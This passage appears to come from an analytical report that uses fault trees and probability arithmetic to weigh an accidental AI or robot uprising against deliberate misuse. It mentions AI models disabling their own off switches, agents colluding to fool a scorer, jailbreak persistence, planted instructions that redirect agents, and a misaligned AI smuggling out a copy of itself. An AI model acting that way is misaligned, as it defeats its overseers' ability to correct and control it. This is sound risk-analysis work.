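| The relay that powers the pump | 3 in 100,000 | 86% |
| The tank itself | 5 in 1,000,000 | 14% |
| The pressure switch and the timer | 1 in 100,000,000 | under 0.1% |
| The pressure switch and a second relay | 3 in 1,000,000,000 | under 0.1% |
| The pressure switch and the start switch | 3 in 1,000,000,000 | under 0.1% |

Most of the routes require two failures, but together they add almost nothing to the danger. Nearly all of it comes from one relay. If the relay's contacts stick, the pump keeps running whatever the pressure switch and the timer do. Vesely and colleagues advise designers to put AND gates as near the top of the fault tree as possible, so that no single failure can cause the accident.

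The tank also served as a classroom exercise. The students' most common mistake was to go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch and miss the relay. A student who did this would have left out 86% of the risk, however carefully they analysed the safeguards. The sceptics' lists may have the same flaw, because a list of the safeguards that would have to fail can omit a failure that bypasses them all.

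### Barrett and Baum's tree

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people in every respect, and then causes a global catastrophe. Near the top, six conditions all have to hold:

- it is possible for an AI to become superintelligent in this way;
- people create a "seed" AI that can start the process;
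- people fail to contain it;
- people fail to make its goals safe;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum, who take the danger seriously, agree with the sceptics that this kind of catastrophe would happen only if several conditions were all met. Their agreement covers only the type of scenario they chose to study, and they accept that AI could do great harm in others.

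The tree has many OR gates lower down. For example, people could fail to make the AI's goals safe because they did not try, because they chose a goal that was unsafe in theory, because they made a coding error, or because an adversary interfered. Apart from the adversary's interference, which would be deliberate, any of these could be a single mistake or a single decision to save time.

Barrett and Baum labelled one gate in the tree "AND/OR?" because they did not know which type it should be. The gate concerns four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to further training. Any one of these might be enough, since an AI that accepts training could learn better goals later. The gate would then be an AND, because safety would fail only if all four measures failed. But all four might be needed, since safe goals are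 little use if they change as the AI improves itself. In that case one failure would be enough, and the gate would be an OR.

Suppose that each measure has a 10% chance of failing, like each of the sceptics' errors, and that the failures are independent. With an AND gate, the chance that the measures fail to make the AI safe is

0.1⁴ = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. With an OR gate it is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

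or about 1 in 3. The engineers are equally careful in both calculations. What differs is whether their measures can replace one another, and the sceptics assume that they can.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. In a 2017 follow-up, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy tried some out on a dispute between two writers on AI, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. For convenience, they set the probabilities of three of the six conditions at 100%. For Bostrom's position, they put the chance that containment fails at 60%, the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals at 90%, and the chance that it fails to give itself safe goals at 95%, which multiply to 51%. For Goertzel's position, they put the same three chances at 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 10%.

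They weighted the two positions by their own judgement and arrived at about 25%. They warn that this is probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, partly because nobody may ever build a seed AI. They also suggest that the conditions may not be independent, because cutting an AI off from the world makes it easier to contain but may also prevent it from learning what people value.

### A small tree for robots

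Suppose that people already rely on many capable robots and that one AI model runs them all. At the top of the tree, an AND gate joins two events: the robots act against people, and people can't stop them. The robots could act against people for either of two reasons:

- W: the model learns a wrong goal in training;
- L: a sound model receives a badly worded instruction that gives no weight to people's safety, and the company sends it to the whole fleet.

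People could be unable to stop them because

- D: they depend on the robots so heavily that they can't afford to switch them off, as Warwick predicted; or
- B and R: the remote stop breaks *and* people can't reach the switches on the robots themselves.

The tree has four minimal cut sets: W with D, L with D, W with B and R, and L with B and R. If all the events are independent and each has a 1% chance (an invented figure), the chance of an uprising is about 1 in 5,000. About 99% of that comes from the two pairs that include dependence (D), which isn't a design error.

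Suppose that a model with a wrong goal would always disable its own switches. W then belongs on both sides of the AND gate, like the valve in the pumping system, and is enough by itself to cause an uprising, so the chance of one rises to about 1 in 100. If such a model disabled the switches only one time in ten, the chance would be about 1 in 840, which is still six times the original figure.

The same tree can show how to stay safe. Vesely and colleagues do this by swapping the AND and OR gates and replacing each failure with its absence. In the original robot tree, people are safe if neither the training nor the instructions goes wrong, whatever happens to the switches. They are also safe if they avoid depending on the robots and keep either the remote stop or the switches on the robots working. But if a wrong goal disables the switches, good switches no longer protect against bad training,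 and sound training becomes essential.

### How much extra routes add

Suppose that someone finds two more routes to an uprising, and that each needs four independent errors with a 10% chance each, like the sceptics' own. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

P(A or B or C) ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0003,

or 3 in 10,000. A sceptic could concede all of this and still call an uprising very improbable. It would take at least a hundred such routes to bring the chance up to 1 in 100, whereas one route that needed only two of the errors would do so alone. More generally, *k* routes that each need *n* independent errors of probability *p* have a combined chance of at most *k* × *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, removing one error from every route raises this limit as much as finding ten times as many routes.

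Sotala's alternatives can add more than this, because they occur at each stage of the chain. Suppose that each of the sceptics' four conditions could arise in three independent ways, each with a 10% chance. The chance of each condition is then

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271,

and the chance of all four is 0.271⁴, or about 1 in 185. Three ways at each of four stages make 81 different combinations, and the chance of an uprising is more than fifty times the original figure.

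A sceptic can fairly reply that the 10% was meant to cover every way a condition could arise, in which case listing the ways doesn't change the estimate. But someone estimating the chance that an off-switch fails can easily think only of broken switches and forget that a robot army might leave its operators no time to use one. Anyone who puts a probability on a condition therefore has to say whether it covers such causes.

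Routes can also overlap. Suppose that there are fifty routes, and that all of them need the same wrong goal, which has a 10% chance. Each also needs one further condition of its own, again with a 10% chance, so each route has a 1% chance. Someone who treated the fifty routes as independent would get

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The correct answer is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 0.099,

because without the wrong goal none of the fifty can happen. Adding more routes could never bring the total above 10%.

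Every accidental uprising needs machines whose aims set them against people, so a sceptic with strong reasons to think such aims very unlikely could ignore the number of routes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen? (2026)*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, offers one such reason. It argues that current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or ignore common sense to finish it, but by and large don't pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal of their own. If so, one AI can monitor another without the two conspiring, which would make many routes less likely at once.

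The OpenAI agents that worked together to fool a scorer in July 2026 fit the first part of this argument, since everything they did served the task. They fit the second part less well, because they conspired without having any goal unrelated to the task. Even according to the essay, bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful once AI systems do high-stakes work, and worse kinds may appear as models improve.

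### Soares's list of things that must go right

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that most possible futures end in ruin and that humanity survives in only a narrow range of them. He noticed that people often took him to believe the opposite, that AI would destroy humanity only through an unlikely series of events. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes at more than 90%, not counting deliberate misuse.

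The argument concerns AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Soares thinks that many things have to go right:

- There has to be a way of using early AGI to stop anyone from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know it and have time to carry it out.
- Researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
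- The organisation has to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

If survival requires A and B and C, ruin follows if A or B or C fails. The same swap of AND and OR gates turns a tree of failures into a tree of successes. The sceptics say that disaster needs many things to go wrong, while Soares says that many things must go right for safety. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an encyclopedia-style entry, draws this contrast between Carlsmith's six premises and Soares's model, and notes that both are simplifications. A real disaster might require A and B to fail together, or only C to fail. Soares also admits that his conditions aren't fully disjunctive, since a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team.

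Soares's list can't simply replace the sceptics' list, because he addresses a different question, namely what it would take for someone to use AGI to make the world safe. A leak of the technology counts as a failure on his list, but several other things would have to go wrong before a leak led to robots attacking anyone.

Soares also leaves out a premise that matters to sceptics, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. A commenter called titotal objected that he treats this as nearly certain without stating it as a step. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that evolution never selected people for doing science, so machines built for it should easily surpass them. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also describes more than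 one way for AI to outperform people, since speed or mathematical ability, for example, might each be enough. These are good reasons to expect AI to outthink people, but weaker reasons to expect robots to win a conflict, because a robot army also needs electricity and spare parts.

### Lists that are too long

The multiple-stage fallacy makes an event look improbable by multiplying too many low probabilities. A long list of routes to an uprising can make one look too likely, if each route is assigned a small but non-negligible probability and these are added up without checking whether the routes overlap.

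Soares raises this objection to his own argument and calls it the "dual fallacy". If ten things have to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is about 11% if they are independent, but 80% if they all depend on whether people are competent. Soares agrees that his conditions are correlated and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their probabilities. He adds that listing more problems cannot push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

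He doesn't expect to be wrong. His evidence includes the US government's ban on private testing early in the Covid-19 pandemic. But then most of his confidence comes from one judgement about competence, and the length of the list adds little. A sceptic can dispute that judgement by pointing to the airlines, which have made crashes very rare.

Sotala's summary table lists nine sources of dangerous capability and nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy, which make 81 pairs. He stresses that the sources of capability are not mutually exclusive. Faster computers could help an AI to design cleverer AIs, for instance, so several pairs may describe the same future. Counting them as independent could therefore overstate the risk. If each pair were given a 1% chance, the chance of catastrophe would come to about 56%, though Sotala makes no such calculation. In some pairs, a criminal or terrorist releases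 the AI, which is not an accident if they do it to cause harm.

Vague entries cause a different problem, because it is hard to give them a sensible probability, as Kaufman found with cryonics. Sotala includes "Something else" among the crucial capabilities, and Barrett and Baum add an "other" branch in several places. Including such entries is honest, because nobody can list every route in advance.

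The catch-all category in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is a "hot mess", in which many factors combine to produce a terrible result. The essay treats this as the most likely way for things to go badly. That may be right, but almost any bad future would fit this category, including many in which no robot resists anyone. Most of the essay's other categories, such as terrorism and the seizure of power by a small group of people, aren't accidental uprisings either.

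### How people judge "and" and "or"

Psychologists have tested whether people can estimate such combinations by intuition. In *On the subjective probability of compound events (1973)*, Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a well-known paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes three of them:

- drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red, which has a 50% chance;
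- drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting it back each time, which has a 48% chance;
- drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven tries. In both cases they chose the less likely event. Bar-Hillel concluded that people overestimate the probability of conjunctions and underestimate that of disjunctions. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the chance of red on each of the seven tries, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust far enough.

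Later studies found similar errors. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, report that people often overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which cannot be true. People who make this error seem to average the two chances.

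Like the conjunction fallacy, this bias helps the sceptics if an uprising requires many things to go wrong together. But if safety requires sound training, clear instructions *and* working switches, the same bias will make people too confident that everything will go right. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a nuclear reactor, which can malfunction if any essential component fails. Even when each component is very unlikely to fail, people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one will.

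The experiments can't settle which description fits robots. The people in them also knew the exact odds and drew the marbles independently, but nobody knows the odds that a robot will learn a wrong goal. The bias isn't a reason to adjust a properly calculated figure either, since it affects people who guess the combined chance instead of working it out.

Fault trees can mislead people too. *Fault trees*, a study of how people judge these diagrams, found that participants were quite insensitive to what a tree left out and saw a branch as more important when the researchers split it in two. Readers who see only the sceptics' list are therefore unlikely to notice a missing route, and readers of Sotala's nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy may worry more than if he had grouped them into three.

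## Accident compared with deliberate misuse

Sceptics who think an accidental uprising would take too many mistakes often conclude that people who use robots to do harm are the more likely danger. Bryson and Kime came close to this view. Aylett and Vargas explain why no uprising is coming soon, then write that what people do with the technology is what matters. They think the robots people imagine could become real if we let free-flying drones decide who is a terrorist and kill them, and they call automated lethal weapons "a definite threat".

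The conclusion may well be right, but it needs a separate argument, because showing that accidents are improbable doesn't show that misuse is any more probable.

### What a hostile person makes easier

The sceptics' argument, as reconstructed earlier, is that an uprising requires robots with a dangerous aim, the power to overcome people, independence from human upkeep and no working off switch. A hostile person can deal with three of these requirements by supplying the aim, disabling the switch and hiring mechanics. The robots' dependence on human technicians is the best protection against an accidental uprising today, but it is much less of an obstacle to deliberate misuse.

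*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI can do harm without malfunctioning, by correctly following a user's harmful instructions. If each of the sceptics' conditions has a 10% chance and deliberate misuse leaves only the power to overcome people in doubt, the chance of success is 1 in 10, a thousand times the sceptics' figure of 1 in 10,000 for an accident.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy accepts that a sceptic might be able to rule out any particular route to a dangerous AI. But he thinks that "nothing could be done against someone purposefully designing a dangerous AI", and he considers this the strongest argument against scepticism about AI risk. Some sceptics answer that it makes no difference whether a person or an AI is behind a malicious act. Yampolskiy replies that people can often defeat human enemies, but a more intelligent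 AI would be harder to defeat and might find surprising ways to do harm.

This refutes the claim that the risk is zero, but it doesn't show that the risk is large, because wanting to do harm doesn't give someone an army of robots. To reduce the risk, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes letting only vetted users have models with dangerous abilities, monitoring how people use them, and limiting how many employees can get at the model itself. Any of these measures might fail, but a would-be attacker has to get past them.

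### Counting both sides alike

The factor of a thousand comes from an unfair comparison. The 1 in 10,000 is the chance that an accidental uprising happens at all, whereas the 1 in 10 is the chance that an attack succeeds *if* somebody who controls a suitable fleet launches one. A fair comparison would compare the chance of an accident leading many robots to attack people who can't stop them with the chance of deliberate misuse doing so.

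Deliberate misuse replaces three of the four conditions for an accident with three others. Somebody has to want a robot attack and attempt it, have access to enough robots or to the model that runs them, and have the skill to get past the safeguards. If these three conditions and the one that remains each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000, the same as for an accident. The list is, if anything, too short, because the victims also have to respond too slowly and the attacker has to keep control of the robots.

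But assuming that the conditions are independent is no safer here than it was for accidents. A government that decided to turn robots on its own population would probably already own the robots, employ engineers who understood them and command the police who might otherwise intervene. If its decision made access and skill certain, the chance would rise to 1 in 100. In the earlier worked example, where one wrong goal made the other conditions more likely, the chance of an accidental uprising was 1 in 80. All these numbers are invented, so we can't use them to judge which danger is greater. But they show that a sceptic can make misuse look far more likely than an accident by multiplying independent chances for accidents but not for attacks.

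How much harm a private individual could do depends on their access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, explain that anyone who can use a model can try to trick it with a disguised request. Retraining it requires deeper access, and altering its internal workings generally requires having the model itself. Someone who steals a model has much the same access as its developers, and even the CIA and the US National Security Agency have had severe security breaches. A customer with one household robot could injure a few people, but an attack by thousands of robots would more plausibly come from an army, an insider, or a hacker who had broken into the system that updates them.

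Attackers have an advantage because they can keep trying. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of disguised prompts, but even against a model that resistant, an attacker with 200 different prompts could expect one to work. Ordinary malfunctions, such as a worn part or a mistyped line of code, involve no search for a way around the safeguards, but a capable AI with a wrong goal might search for one. Attackers' persistence is therefore a reason to think misuse is more likely than ordinary malfunctions, but not more likely than misalignment.

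### Keeping control of the robots

An attacker also needs robots that obey. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that large-scale misuse is possible only if the AI is at least somewhat aligned with the attacker. Otherwise the attacker can't rely on it to carry out a multi-step plan. It may also matter whether the AI adjusts when the attacker's wishes change. An AI whose goals match the attacker's only at the start might continue an attack after the attacker wants a ceasefire.

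Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody orders a fleet of capable robots to attack people, and an 80% chance that such a fleet would obey that person throughout. The chance of an attack that stays under the person's control is then 0.8%, and the chance of one that escapes it is 0.2%. If engineers made the robots more obedient, an uncontrolled attack would become less likely and a controlled one more likely.

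The two dangers are therefore connected. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they make a model better at doing what someone wants, whoever that is. But reducing one risk doesn't have to increase the other. A model might be aligned well enough not to seize power but still be of little use to a would-be dictator. It might also be obedient enough for one catastrophic act of misuse and still be likely to turn on people later. If misuse does prove more likely than accident, one reason may be that engineers worked hard to prevent accidents, so the difference wouldn't be a good reason to stop that work.

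### Mixed cases

Suppose a terrorist orders a fleet of robots to attack one building, and they go on to attack the rest of the city and resist every attempt to recall them. The attack on the building is misuse, but what follows is an accidental uprising as defined here, because not even the attacker intended it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which sorts harm by whether an AI agent's operator is benign or malicious, would classify the whole event as malicious. Shah and colleagues treat misuse and misalignment as overlapping. They give the reverse example, in which a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of itself.

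The person who sets the machines loose may not be malicious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the possible causes of lost control, a person who deliberately directs an AI to undermine human control. That person might believe that people should have less control over AI, or have grown attached to an AI and want to free it for ethical reasons. They would have intended the loss of control but not the deaths that followed.

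In another kind of mixed case, a small attack sets off a large fault. A burglar might use a flaw like the one in Unitree's robots to take over one machine and unknowingly trigger a defect shared by the whole fleet. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, counts attacks carried out through someone else's system as misuse. *Who Owns This Agent?* uses the category "benign operators" for a similar case, in which an outsider plants instructions that redirect an innocent owner's agent. The same event could therefore support either side of the argument, depending on the classification.

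An owner who knowingly skips a safeguard is negligent, and this report counts any resulting deaths as accidents. But *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) uses "misuse" for both accidental and malicious cases. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a scheme that avoids this ambiguity by making negligence a separate category.

Even the drones that worry Aylett and Vargas are partly a case of deliberate harm and partly one of accident. An army that sent them out would intend to kill terrorists, but if the drones mistook a wedding party for a terrorist cell, nobody would have intended those deaths.

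These choices can reverse the comparison. The table sorts 100 imaginary robot disasters by cause and shows which ones each of three rules would count as misuse.

| What happened | Disasters | A hostile person started it | Someone intended the final harm | Someone knowingly broke a safety rule or the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker kept control throughout | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker lost control | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
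| A small attack set off a shared fault | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| An owner skipped a safeguard | 20 | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody did anything wrong on purpose | 20 | No | No | No |
| **Total counted as misuse** | **100** | **60** | **30** | **80** |

Misuse accounts for 30, 60 or 80 of the same 100 disasters, depending on the rule for counting mixed cases. Anyone who says misuse is more likely than accident should state which rule they are using or, better, give a separate figure for the mixed cases.

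The 30 disasters in the first row are not strictly uprisings, since the attacker could still call the robots off. A sceptic who says that misuse is more likely than an accidental uprising may therefore be comparing two different kinds of event, which Whitby and Oliver kept separate. That comparison is reasonable for deciding what to worry about, but it is not evidence about how likely an uprising is.

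### What experts estimate

Most recorded harm from AI has been accidental. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* examined 92 incidents and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. In two of those, the "malicious" party was the software, as when the AI in a video game exploited a bug to overpower human players. But these figures are at least five years old, and small incidents are a poor guide to catastrophes. Someone who wants to do harm may try to cause a lot of it, so malice could well cause a larger share of the worst events.

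The most authoritative official comparison, written by Bengio and colleagues with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives no probabilities. It separates malicious use from malfunctions and classes loss of control as a malfunction. The evidence for misuse is much firmer, since criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. Loss of control would require an AI that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts' views range from calling this implausible to thinking it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems did not yet have the necessary abilities, but their evidence predates December 2025 and so does not include the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026.

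Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI "mistakes" to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They use "mistakes" to mean harm that the AI causes without realising it, such as overloading a power line that needs repair. An accidental uprising would mostly come under misalignment, one of the two sources they consider more likely to cause severe harm, so their comparison doesn't support scepticism about an uprising.

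The best estimates come from a Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would lead by 2030 to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and another assuming practical, cost-effective precautions.

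| Risk | As things are | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |

The first row covers deliberate use of AI as a weapon, and the second covers misalignment. The third covers both, because dangerous capabilities could do harm through misuse, misalignment or an ordinary failure.

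The experts considered misuse only slightly more likely than misalignment. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from about 15% to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. The two estimates also came from different groups, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists may be poorly calibrated and unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for much worse catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths.

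Other well-known estimates don't separate accident from misuse. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but the question did not distinguish misuse from loss of control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. His estimate combines the risk from the model itself with the risk from people, organisations and states, according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

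People who separate accidents from deliberate misuse disagree about which is the greater risk. Bentham's Bulldog put misuse at about 8% and misaligned superintelligence at 2.6%, while Christiano ranked accidents above misuse.

None of these estimates is specific to robots, and there seems to be no published figure for how much of the risk of a robot uprising comes from accident and how much from misuse. The Delphi study puts autonomous weapons in the same category as computer viruses and biological weapons, and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if it involved no robots. Robots that attacked people of their own accord would probably fall under misalignment, along with many disasters that don't involve robots.

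### Likelier does not mean the only danger

Even if misuse is more likely than an accident, the chance of an accident could be anything up to the chance of misuse. Cancer, for example, is common even though heart disease kills more people. In the Delphi study, an accident is about four-fifths as likely as misuse, and on Bentham's Bulldog's figures it is about a third as likely. To show that the risk of an accident is negligible, a sceptic needs a well-supported estimate of that risk that doesn't rely on the comparison with misuse.

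The ranking is also a poor guide to choosing precautions. A physical off switch within the victims' reach could stop an attacker's robots as well as misaligned ones, if nobody had disabled it. Vetting customers would not correct a wrong goal that a model had learned in training, and training a model to be more obedient might help whoever stole it. The experts in the Delphi study expected practical precautions to reduce the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points and the risk from misalignment by eight.
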